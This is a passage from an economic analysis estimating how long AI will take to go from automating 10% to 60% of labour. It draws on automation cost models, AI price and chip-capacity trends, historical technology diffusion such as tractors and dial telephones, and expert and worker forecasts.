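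Svanberg and colleagues assumed that AI could do all of these tasks, so any wait between 10% and 60% comes from costs alone. They found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share to rise in a straight line. Doubling the value of the AI's work, which affects the decision in the same way as halving its cost, raised the share from 23% to 30%. If every halving adds seven percentage points, going from 10% to 60% takes just over seven halvings:

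| Yearly fall in the cost of a system | Time for the cost to halve | Time from 10% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 47 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 22 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 7 years |
| 90% | 4 months | 2 years |

The seven-point step is extrapolated from one part of the range, but it is roughly consistent with the rest. Some tasks weren't worth automating even with a $1,000 system, while others would have justified one costing more than $100 million, a range of at least 17 halvings in cost.

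The first two rows are the most realistic for systems that each firm builds for itself. Svanberg and colleagues expected computing to get about 22% cheaper each year, but most of the cost in the bakery example is engineers' time. This is why Brookings expected a slow second phase of automation. General-purpose models have since weakened this argument, because a firm can now rent a model that already reads invoices and inspects photographs.

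### When partial automation is cheaper

In the 2024 study, firms could choose only between a person and a machine that does the whole task equally well. Li and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, also allowed anything in between. They studied 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and asked 3,778 people who knew the work how accurately it must be done. They then used GPT-4o to split each task into separate visual decisions and count the possible answers to each.

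The model first uses training experiments to estimate the cost of reaching a given accuracy. It then converts accuracy into working time using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For example, an inspector who sorts parts into eight equally common grades has to settle the equivalent of three yes-or-no questions. If AI narrows the choice to two grades, one question remains, and in the simplest case the inspector's time falls by two-thirds. The firm picks the accuracy that minimises the combined cost of AI and labour.

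That point often comes well before full automation, because the last improvements in accuracy are expensive. In the cost formula Svanberg and colleagues used, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many training examples. A firm may pay for a system that handles the easy cases and keep a person for the rest.

Li and colleagues estimate that when each firm has its own system, about 11% of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. The earlier study's figure was 23%, probably in part because it counted all the pay for any task that passed the test. When one provider serves every firm that does a task, the share worth automating rises sharply, and firms that adopt the system typically automate the large majority of the task.

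Li and colleagues expect partial automation to be the cheapest option for many tasks in the long run, which would limit the share that is profitable to automate and lengthen the interval. But the limit depends on the cost of accuracy, which a new general-purpose model can lower for thousands of tasks at once. The sharp rise under shared systems also gives reason to doubt that the limit would be low.

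### How quickly AI gets cheaper

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

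The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

If running AI costs ten times as much as a firm can afford when it first masters a task, the task becomes profitable after about 11 months at the average rate. The effect on the interval depends on how this starting price differs between the tasks around 10% and those around 60%:

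| Starting price at 10%, as a multiple of what firms can afford | Starting price at 60% | Change if prices fall 13-fold a year | Change if prices fall 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | None | None |
| 1 | 10 | 11 months longer | 18 months longer |
| 1 | 100 | 22 months longer | 3 years longer |
| 10 | 1 | 11 months shorter | 18 months shorter |

The second and third rows seem more likely than the last. AI may need many attempts or long reasoning to do the harder tasks, and firms can afford to spend less on automating work that pays less. Lower pay alone has little effect, though, because if the later tasks pay half as much per hour, a thirteenfold yearly fall in AI prices makes up the difference in about three months.

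These rates apply to running costs, and other costs may fall more slowly. An AI that answers exam questions for a fraction of a cent may still need several attempts at a real project and a person to approve the result. In the invoice example, making the AI thirteen times cheaper saves $1.85 an hour, but the firm still pays $8 for checking. If the tasks automated near the 60% mark need much more checking or adapting than those near 10%, cheap computing won't stop the interval from lengthening. Prices could also fall more slowly if AI companies have been selling below cost.

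### Whether there are enough chips

If every task takes the same computing power per hour of human work, automating 60% of labour takes six times as much as automating 10%. If the additional 50% takes ten times as much per hour, the total is 51 times as much, because the first 10% uses 10 units of computing power and the next 50% uses 500.

Epoch AI's Jason Li estimates from chip sales that world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). At that pace, a sixfold increase would take 1.2 years and a 51-fold increase 2.6 years. Chips with faster memory and faster links to other chips count for more in the estimate, because agents need both to work through long tasks with large models. Raw computing power, measured by arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, grew only 2.6-fold in the same year.

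| Yearly growth in capacity | Sixfold increase | 51-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold (running agents, latest year) | 1.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 3.3-fold (all AI computing power since 2022) | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.6-fold (8-bit computing power, latest year) | 1.9 years | 4.1 years |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's estimate of the longer trend. Epoch AI expects capacity for agents to grow more slowly than 4.6-fold a year. Much of the recent growth came from newer chips that suit agents better, and that gain shrinks once those chips make up most of the world's capacity. Companies would then have to rely more on buying additional chips or improving chip design. They already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and buildings, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up the growth of chip production would take dramatic economic changes. The slowdown may still be mild, because the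 total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped, which measures how fast they can read and write data, has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count.

Companies can build data centres while AI improves, so the interval is the longer of the time needed for enough chips and the time needed for capable enough AI, rather than the sum of the two. Suppose the world has just enough chips when AI becomes able to do 10% of labour, and AI takes another 2.8 years to become good enough for 60%. At the fastest growth in the table, chip capacity increases the required 51-fold in 2.6 years and causes no delay. If capacity grows only 2.6-fold a year, the chips arrive 1.3 years late. If AI speeds up its own development and is good enough for 60% after 1.7 years, the chips arrive late even at the fastest growth, and the interval is 2.6 years.

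Better software shortens the wait for chips. If it cut the computing power needed for a given piece of work by two-thirds each year, about the rate at which training has become more efficient, a 51-fold increase in work would take a year and a half.

### How many workers the chips could match

When AI can automate 10% of labour, plenty of chips may be spare, depending on which models the work requires. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on chips built with the memory that manufacturers ship from 2025 to 2027. It focuses on memory because the supply of memory limits how many AI chips companies can make. The estimate includes chips that don't exist yet, so it is higher than the number of agents that the chips of December 2026 could run.

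With the most capable models, the chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Each agent can work all 168 hours a week, so together they could work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could match the hours of about 8 billion full-time employees.

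The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so 10% of their labour is equivalent to 350 million jobs and 60% to 2.1 billion. Companies also need chips to train models and run experiments. If a fifth of computing power went to paying customers, which Li and Bye call a conservative assumption, the most capable models could cover 1% to 4% of the world's working hours and DeepSeek's efficient model about 46%. If most work needed the most capable models, a chip shortage would delay reaching both thresholds. If DeepSeek's model were good enough for most work, there would already be enough chips for 10%, and there would be enough for 60% within a few months.

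In these comparisons, an hour of an agent's time counts as an hour of a person's. Agents often work much faster than people, which would let the same number of chips do more work, but agents also waste time on failed attempts.

Using the most capable models for everything would be expensive too. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing power served customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the lower revenue estimate goes with the lower estimate of the number of agents, customers would pay $18 to $45 an hour for each agent. Many Americans earn that much, so firms could profitably use agents for ordinary jobs only if the agents worked faster than people or cost less.

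Recent evidence on whether demand for AI chips will exceed supply is mixed. Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it (*Is a compute crunch coming?*). But late in 2026, The Information reported a sudden surplus of AI servers (*Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*). Li and Bye also think supply could exceed demand, since AI companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold annually. A surplus makes it less likely that a chip shortage would hold AI back at 10%, but it is weak evidence about whether there would be enough chips for 60%, which would take at least six times as much capacity and perhaps 50 times.

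## How long earlier technologies took to go from 10% to 60% use

Employers often take years to adopt a technology that works and would save them money. Hybrid corn went from 10% of Iowa's corn acreage to 60% in less than three years, but tractors took 27 years to spread from 10% of American farms to 60%. Factory motors, dial telephones and home computers took 15 to 18 years. These figures measure use, while the 10-to-60 interval for AI measures what it can do, so they are a better guide to how slowly employers might adopt AI than to how fast it will improve. The few records of what older machines could do suggest that use can lag ability by decades.

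### From corn to smartphones

| Technology | Measure (United States) | Passed 10% | Passed 60% | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Share of Iowa's corn acreage | 1936 | 1938 | 2.6 years |
| Smartphones | Share of adults who own one | about 2008 | 2014 | 6 years |
| Internet | Share of people who use it | 1995 | 2002 | 7 years |
| Dial telephones | Share of Bell System telephones | 1925 | 1940 | 15 years |
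| Home computers | Share of households with one | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years |
| Electric motors | Share of factory horsepower | 1903 | 1921 | 18 years |
| Tractors | Share of farm horsepower | 1920 | 1938 | 18 years |
| Tractors | Share of farms with one | 1927 | 1954 | 27 years |

Most of the dates fall between two surveys and were estimated by drawing a straight line from one to the next. For corn, *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) reports that the hybrid share in Iowa rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940, and a logistic curve through those points takes 2.6 years to go from 10% to 60%. In Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, motors made up 4.8% of the total capacity of factory engines and motors in 1899, 11.6% in 1904, 55% in 1919 and 73% in 1925.

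Time's *A. T. & T* reports that nearly 1.5 million of the Bell System's 12.7 million telephones, just under 12%, were automatic after rapid growth in 1925. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) puts the automatic share at 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940. The home computer dates come from Census Bureau surveys and the internet dates from World Bank figures. The Pew Research Center first asked about smartphones in 2011, when 35% of adults had one, so the 2008 date is a rough estimate.

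Tractors appear twice because the two measures differ widely. In 1940, tractors supplied 65% of the horsepower on American farms, but only 23% of farms had one, according to Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*. Large farms bought tractors first, and a tractor was much more powerful than a horse. Similarly, AI could do 60% of all work by value well before 60% of employers use it.

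National figures can also make adoption look slower than it was in most places. In eight of the nine regions that Olmstead and Rhode list, tractors took 18 to 25 years to go from 10% of farms to 60%. But the Southeast reached the 10% mark more than 20 years after the northern plains, so the same rise took 27 years nationally. AI could likewise spread quickly within each occupation but slowly through the whole economy, if some occupations start much later than others.

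### Why corn spread faster than tractors

Farmers needed seed every year, so they could switch to hybrid corn without scrapping anything. They could also try it on one field first, and almost nobody planted only hybrid corn the first time. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn. The same percentage gain meant more bushels on good land, and farmers in high-yielding areas switched faster.

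In the slower areas, the growth rate was about half of Iowa's. Griliches expected the share in the South to level off at 70% to 80%. With that ceiling and half Iowa's growth rate, going from 10% to 60% takes six to seven years. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land, so the share levelled off at 30% to 60%, and most of those areas never passed 60%.

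Profit may not fully explain why farmers adopted hybrid corn. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, argues that it had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. He credits much of the early adoption to a government publicity campaign directed by Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company. Droughts in 1934 and 1936 showed that one experimental hybrid could survive dry weather, and later varieties yielded more. If Sutch is right, farmers began switching before hybrid corn was clearly better, so even a fast rise in use doesn't reliably show when a technology became good enough.

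A new technology spreads more slowly when the machines it replaces last a long time. If a machine lasts 20 years and owners replace it only when it wears out, at most 5% of them switch each year, so going from 10% to 60% takes at least ten years. If it lasts two years, the same rise could take one year. This helps explain why smartphones spread much faster than tractors, although many people kept simple phones for longer than they had to. A monthly AI subscription is more like seed than a tractor, since a firm can start or cancel it without scrapping expensive equipment.

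In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode argue that farms used both for so long because farmers had to decide when to replace the horses they already had, and that the prices of horses and their feed responded to the spread of tractors. As demand for horses falls, they get cheaper, and keeping them makes more sense. Something similar could slow the adoption of AI if people who compete with it accept lower wages.

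Farm size also affected tractor adoption. In 1940, more than three-quarters of farms producing $6,000 to $9,999 worth of output had a tractor. Some farmers expanded their farms to suit their tractors. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average.

Falling tractor prices seem to have mattered less than one would expect. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, notes that prices fell most sharply early on, but this didn't lead to widespread adoption. Farm wages rose steeply only in the 1940s, which made it expensive to employ people to work with horses. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, find that rising wages and steady improvements in tractors can explain their slow spread without assuming that farmers delayed irrationally.

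### Rebuilding factories and telephone exchanges

Electric motors took 18 years largely because factories were designed for steam. A steam engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Manufacturers at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. In some textile mills, one motor drove more than a thousand looms.

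Next, factories divided their machines into groups with shorter shafts. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could not remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order that suited the work until each machine had its own motor. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards.

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a technology whose productivity gains came late. In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, David (1990) compared economists puzzled by the small effect of computers with an observer in 1900. Electric motors then supplied only about 5% of factory power, about 20 years after the first power stations. The largest productivity gains came two decades after that. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright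 (1999) attribute those gains to a new kind of factory that saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

Telephone switching shows that automating even a single task can take decades. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and they made up more than half of AT&T's staff. Although a mechanical switch was invented in 1889, AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. The company had plenty of money and made its own equipment, so Feigenbaum and Gross look for other causes of the delay.

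They found that almost everything else AT&T did depended on the operators, who also timed calls for billing, helped lost callers and reported faults. To replace them, the company needed new telephones, new directories and customers willing to dial for themselves. Callers also needed a way to dial an exchange's name, so AT&T printed letters next to the numbers on the dial. Regulators had to approve any change in prices.

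City exchanges gained the most from dial service because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers. With 45,000 subscribers, over a billion connections are possible. Small towns gained much less, so the dial share took about five years to rise from 10% to 32% and another ten to reach 60%, though the Depression also slowed the later rise.

### Whether adoption has become faster

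Technologies seem to reach new countries sooner than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that differences in use between countries shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

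These results measure when countries start using a technology and how quickly they catch up with each other, not how long they take to go from 10% to 60% use. A country could adopt a technology 45 years late and then go from 10% to 60% in five years. If every stage of adoption now comes 20 years sooner than it used to, the time between 10% and 60% is unchanged.

The table is only weak evidence that newer technologies spread faster. Its two newest technologies took six and seven years, but the fastest was a seed from the 1930s. The internet and smartphones also had a head start because people already had telephone lines, computers and mobile networks. They became more useful as more people joined, which attracted more users. AI can build on existing technology too, but it only partly shares the advantage of becoming more useful as more people use it, since a firm can use AI to check invoices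 whether or not its competitors do.

The table is also biased toward short intervals, because it includes only technologies that reached 60%. Statisticians rarely keep long records of products that fail, and a technology that stalls at 30% has no 10%-to-60% interval to record. The median interval for the seven technologies is 15 years if tractor use is measured by farms. If four other technologies had passed 10% but never reached 60%, the median for all 11 would be 18 years.

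The use of a technology can even fall. *Technology's Retreat* (1987) reports that a million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920. AI's ability is less likely to fall, because an AI system doesn't become less capable when a company stops using it. But ability can stall, and we can't learn how often that happens by looking only at technologies that succeeded.

### How fast people and firms have taken up AI

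Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026). How much faster depends on whether you count people, firms or hours.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier figure | Later figure | 10-to-60 interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 40%, August 2024 | 55%, August 2025 | about 3 years |
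| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a week | 11%, mid-2023 | 23%, autumn 2025 | 6 to 7 years |
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | 4%, autumn 2023 | 10%, August 2025 | 5 years |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 4%, November 2024 | 6%, August 2025 | 5 to 6 years |

The figures for adults and hours come from surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the figures for employees from Gallup, and the figures for firms from the Census Bureau. The first interval is based on the assumption that use passed 10% in early 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, and 60% around the start of 2026. The other intervals are calculated by assuming logistic growth at the pace between the two dates. All the figures are more than a year old and cover a period when AI was much weaker, so the current pace may be faster.

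If these rates continued, AI would spread through firms about as fast as the internet spread through the population, and three times as fast as electric motors did through factories. But using AI during an hour of work is much less than automating that hour. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* cites an early estimate that workers used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024, and that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. The percentage gain in productivity was a quarter of the percentage of hours in which workers used AI, so at that ratio, using AI in 60% of hours would raise productivity by only 15%.

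Comparisons with the personal computer have a similar problem. Two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas 20% had used a personal computer after three years. But computers were expensive, and people who bought one probably used it often, while trying a chatbot is free. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the computer, at least in its first two years. Comin and colleagues find more generally that once they measure how intensively people use a technology, its spread no longer follows a logistic curve.

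### What older machines could do

Historians have mostly counted machines and their users, so there seems to be no series showing what share of work computers or industrial robots could do in each decade. The tractor is the closest parallel.

Early tractors sat low and had fixed wheels, so they were good for ploughing and harvesting grain but would crush growing corn or cotton. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study which found that farmers could use these tractors for 77% of field operations in grain but only 38% in row crops such as corn. Small grains and corn each covered about 40% of the land under field crops. If we weight them equally, tractors could do about 58% of their field operations.

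By this rough measure, tractors were almost at 60% in 1922, when only about one farm in 20 had one. In 1925, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, which was tall enough to pass over growing plants and could in principle do every field operation. The share of farms with a tractor didn't reach 60% until 29 years later. Even measured by horsepower, use lagged by about 13 years.

The delay was longest where tractors could do only part of the job. Five or six horses could run a whole corn farm, and farmers with a tractor still needed four to six for the work it couldn't do. A tractor that did 38% of the work therefore saved at most a horse or two, and only about 6% of farms in the Corn Belt had a tractor. Gross finds that tractors spread mainly through wheat-growing counties in the late 1920s and through corn-growing counties in the 1930s, once tractors could handle both crops.

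A small office with one bookkeeper is in the same position as the corn farmer. If AI does 38% of the bookkeeping, the office still has to pay a bookkeeper, but a company with 100 bookkeepers could employ fewer. Partial automation should therefore appear first in large organisations, while many small ones wait until AI can do nearly all of a worker's job.

Mechanical telephone switching also became widespread long after it could do most of the operators' work. AT&T's tests in the early 1900s found no real savings, but by about 1917 machines matched operators for speed and accuracy, and the company's engineers expected them to cut the number of operators by 70% to 80%. Use passed 10% in about 1925 and 60% in about 1940. The machines improved over those 15 years, but the interval mostly reflects how long the company took to convert its exchanges.

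Hybrid corn is the exception, because Griliches could separate ability from use. No single hybrid grew well everywhere, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Parts of Iowa had good hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not have them until after 1948. Griliches called hybrid corn "a method of inventing" and treated the year an area reached 10% as the year good seed became available there. Those dates closely matched the results of yield tests, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

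On this reading, the technology took at least 12 years to become usable in every region, while farmers in the best areas took less than three years to adopt it. AI would follow the same pattern if developers had to train it separately for each occupation. In the MIT survey of written tasks, no job family was more than two years behind another, which suggests that this is less of a problem for office work. Robots that need special training for each job fit the pattern more closely.

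Radiology shows that the number of people in a job can be a poor measure of AI's progress on the job's tasks. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check patients' histories, decide how urgent cases are and sign reports.

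Tractors and automatic telephone switches took a long time to go from 10% to 60% use, although they could already do most of the work near the start of that period. Small farms and small exchanges, which had less to gain, adopted them late. If AI follows this pattern, the share of labour that employers automate will take longer to rise from 10% to 60% than the share that AI can automate, and a slow rise in use will be weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

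### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will follow the historical pattern and transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. According to Second Thoughts, they divide the process into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to make better use of them. Each step is slow, and the early steps depend on lessons from the later ones.

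The last point matters most for the 10-to-60 interval because it concerns ability as well as use. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of practice against itself. Waymo's cars had to learn from real roads, and they needed more driving for each improvement. If most jobs are like driving, AI can't learn to do them until employers let it try. If AI needs five rounds of real-world use to go from 10% to 60%, and each round takes two years, the interval would be ten years no matter how many chips developers had.

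Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that tests make AI look more capable than it is, since the easiest work to test is often the least like a real job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could practise law. The medical software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Much of what workers know about their workplace is also secret or unwritten, so developers can't train AI on it.

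The evidence since then is mixed. AI improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index without design studios and animators having to adopt it first. But its poor results on Epoch AI's own office work are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Their argument about feedback seems to hold for hospitals and building sites, but not for most work that developers can copy or check on a computer.

They also expect people to keep supervising AI, and more jobs to consist of telling it what to do and checking the results. New supervisory jobs wouldn't affect the automatable share, which is measured over a fixed list of existing tasks. But if a person always had to check AI's work on a task, that task wouldn't count as automatable.

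### Whether AI can install itself

The usual reply is that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that should speed adoption. Second Thoughts suggests that AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to a job, whereas factories had to adapt to the electric motor. A new version of an AI also reaches every customer at once over the internet, without anyone building a machine or digging up a road. And AI can help a firm reorganise, which a motor couldn't do, by writing the software that connects it to the firm's records, drafting new procedures and training the staff.

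An AI as good as AT&T's engineers could have drawn up the numbering plan, rewritten the billing rules and answered confused customers' questions. But it couldn't have made regulators approve new prices or made subscribers like dialling. It also couldn't have made automation worthwhile in a village with 50 telephones, unless it had made the equipment much cheaper.

Cheaper installation alone may not be enough either. In the 2024 study of computer vision, most visual tasks weren't worth automating even with engineering costs cut by four-fifths. Cutting these costs should help more with general-purpose models that many firms share.

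Competition could speed up adoption more than AI's own efforts. AT&T could convert its exchanges at its own pace because it had a near-monopoly, but most employers don't have that freedom. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that new companies, or countries with few rules, will adopt AI early and take business from those that don't. A new law firm can organise its work around AI from the start, just as a new factory could be built without shafts. Competition has less effect in hospitals, schools and government, where new organisations rarely replace old ones and mistakes have serious consequences.

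If AI does help employers install it, it will presumably help more as it improves. The lag between ability and use would then be shorter at 60% than at 10%, the opposite of what happened with dial telephones, and the share of labour actually automated would go from 10% to 60% faster than the share AI could automate did. Adoption would start slowly and then speed up, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the early figures would greatly overestimate the interval.

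## What forecasts and expert surveys imply

Hardly anyone has forecast how long AI will take to go from automating 10% of labour to automating 60%. Forecasters usually predict when AI will be able to do everything, or what share of work it will be able to do in a single year, and many predict jobs or economic growth instead of what AI can do. Estimating the interval from their answers requires extra assumptions and gives results from about two and a half years to more than 50. The longest estimates deserve little weight, because they depend on the wording of one question and because most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress since early 2025.

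### Why subtracting two median dates can mislead

Even a forecaster who gives a median date for 10% and another for 60% hasn't given a median interval. Suppose someone considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | AI can automate 10% | AI can automate 60% | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, slow progress | 2026 | 2036 | 10 years |
| Later start, fast progress | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
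| Latest start, fast progress | 2032 | 2034 | 2 years |

The median interval across the three futures is two years. Subtracting the median start date (2028) from the median end date (2034) wrongly gives six years, because the two dates come from different futures. None of the three has an interval of six years.

If reaching 10% earlier always meant reaching 60% earlier, the same six dates would pair up as 2026 and 2030, 2028 and 2034, and 2032 and 2036. The median interval would then be four years, although the median dates would be unchanged. The average interval is 4.7 years however the dates pair up, because it always equals the gap between the average dates. But a forecaster who thinks AI may never reach 60% can't give an average date for it.

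The uncertainty in the interval also depends on how strongly the two dates are correlated. If each date has a standard deviation of five years and the two are uncorrelated, the interval has a standard deviation of about seven years. If their correlation is 0.9, the interval's standard deviation is only a little over two years. A high correlation is plausible, since a shortage of chips or a better training method before AI reaches 10% would shift both dates. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure when AI will reach 10% and still be fairly sure how long it will take to go from 10% to 60%.

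### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group answered the same question about every occupation, and gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

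These percentages are the chances that machines can do everything, so the 20 years between 2027 and 2047 reflect the researchers' uncertainty, not how long AI would take to go from a tenth of all work to half of it.

The gap between 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations is strange, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that did every task better than people should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking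 about such a difficult job may have led them to give later dates.

Researchers' forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task depended even on the format of the question. Those who named the year when the chance would reach 50% put this 17 years away, while those who gave the chance for particular years put it 34 years away.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations and uses medians instead of averages. Its central date is 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Under the older method, the answers about occupations don't reach an 80% chance until 2843.

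If AI could do 10% of labour in 2026 and then covered Davidson's distances at a steady pace, going from 10% to 60% would take about 60% of the time remaining until full automation. That would be 13 years if full automation came in 2047, 28 years if it came in 2073 and 54 years if it came in 2116. These figures are rough because Davidson's distances were meant for cognitive tasks. Asking survey respondents about "occupations" instead of "tasks" also makes the interval four times as long, so their answers are weak evidence of its length.

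A newer round, in December 2024, included more than 1,000 researchers. The median researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standard until about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

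*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Grace and colleagues found that most groups they checked responded at similar rates. The surveyed researchers seem to have been too cautious about mathematics, at least.

### What workers expect AI to be able to do

The forecasts that come closest to measuring the automatable share are people's expectations about their own jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. More than half of the employees thought that in 2030 AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of their current work, while 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs.

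The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) reports that American workers expected, on average, that AI would be able to do tasks that take up 28% of their working time by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. If the share was 10% for both in 2025 and follows a logistic curve, going from 10% to 60% would take about ten years based on the workers' average answer and about four based on the staff's.

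Part of this difference comes from the jobs each group does. Anthropic's staff work mostly at computers, while the American sample includes nurses, drivers and cooks. The staff also use frontier AI every day, which may make them better informed, but they have an interest in its success. The American sample better reflects labour as a whole, though its members have less experience with AI.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes another survey, begun in April, that asked Claude users about their work. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports roughly 9,700 respondents. About 33% said AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% said it could do their whole job. In total, about half put the share at 30% or more, so the headline's "half their work" is too strong.

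About 18% of Claude users thought AI could already do at least 60% of their work, and over 35% expected it to do most of their work within a year. If "most" also means at least 60%, and the log-odds kept rising at that pace, the share of users who think AI can do at least 60% of their work would go from 10% to 60% in about three years. However, the share of people whose jobs AI can mostly do isn't quite the same as the share of labour it can automate, and people who choose to use Claude probably have work that suits it.

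### Forecasts of use and jobs

By October 2025, nine people had answered *What percent of workforce tasks performed in 2025 by humans will be* (2025), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus. They expected 29.2% of the tasks that Americans did in 2025 to be primarily automated in 2029. This is a forecast of how much automation will be used, rather than of what AI will be able to do. If employers had automated 1% of those tasks by the end of 2025, a logistic curve that reaches 29.2% in mid-2029 would go from 10% to 60% in two and a half years. If they had automated 5%, it would take nearly four and a half years. A straight line from zero would take six. Even the 29.2% is little more than a guess, because so few people answered.

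Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems performing* is about whole jobs. In June 2026, its 15 forecasters expected AI to replace 9.75% of current workers in 2030 by doing their work from end to end, with a range from about 4% to 20%. This is much lower than the other forecast's 29.2%, but the two are compatible because AI could take over a third of the tasks in every job without replacing anybody. The forecast for whole jobs doesn't imply an interval between 10% and 60%, because it barely reaches 10%.

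In early December 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that the number of Americans in work would be 1% higher than in 2025 by 2027, 0.5% lower by 2030 and 4% lower by 2035. Official projections show employment growing by about 3% over a decade, so the gap between the two by 2035 is around seven percentage points. Metaculus attributes most of this gap to AI, though it can't rule out other causes.

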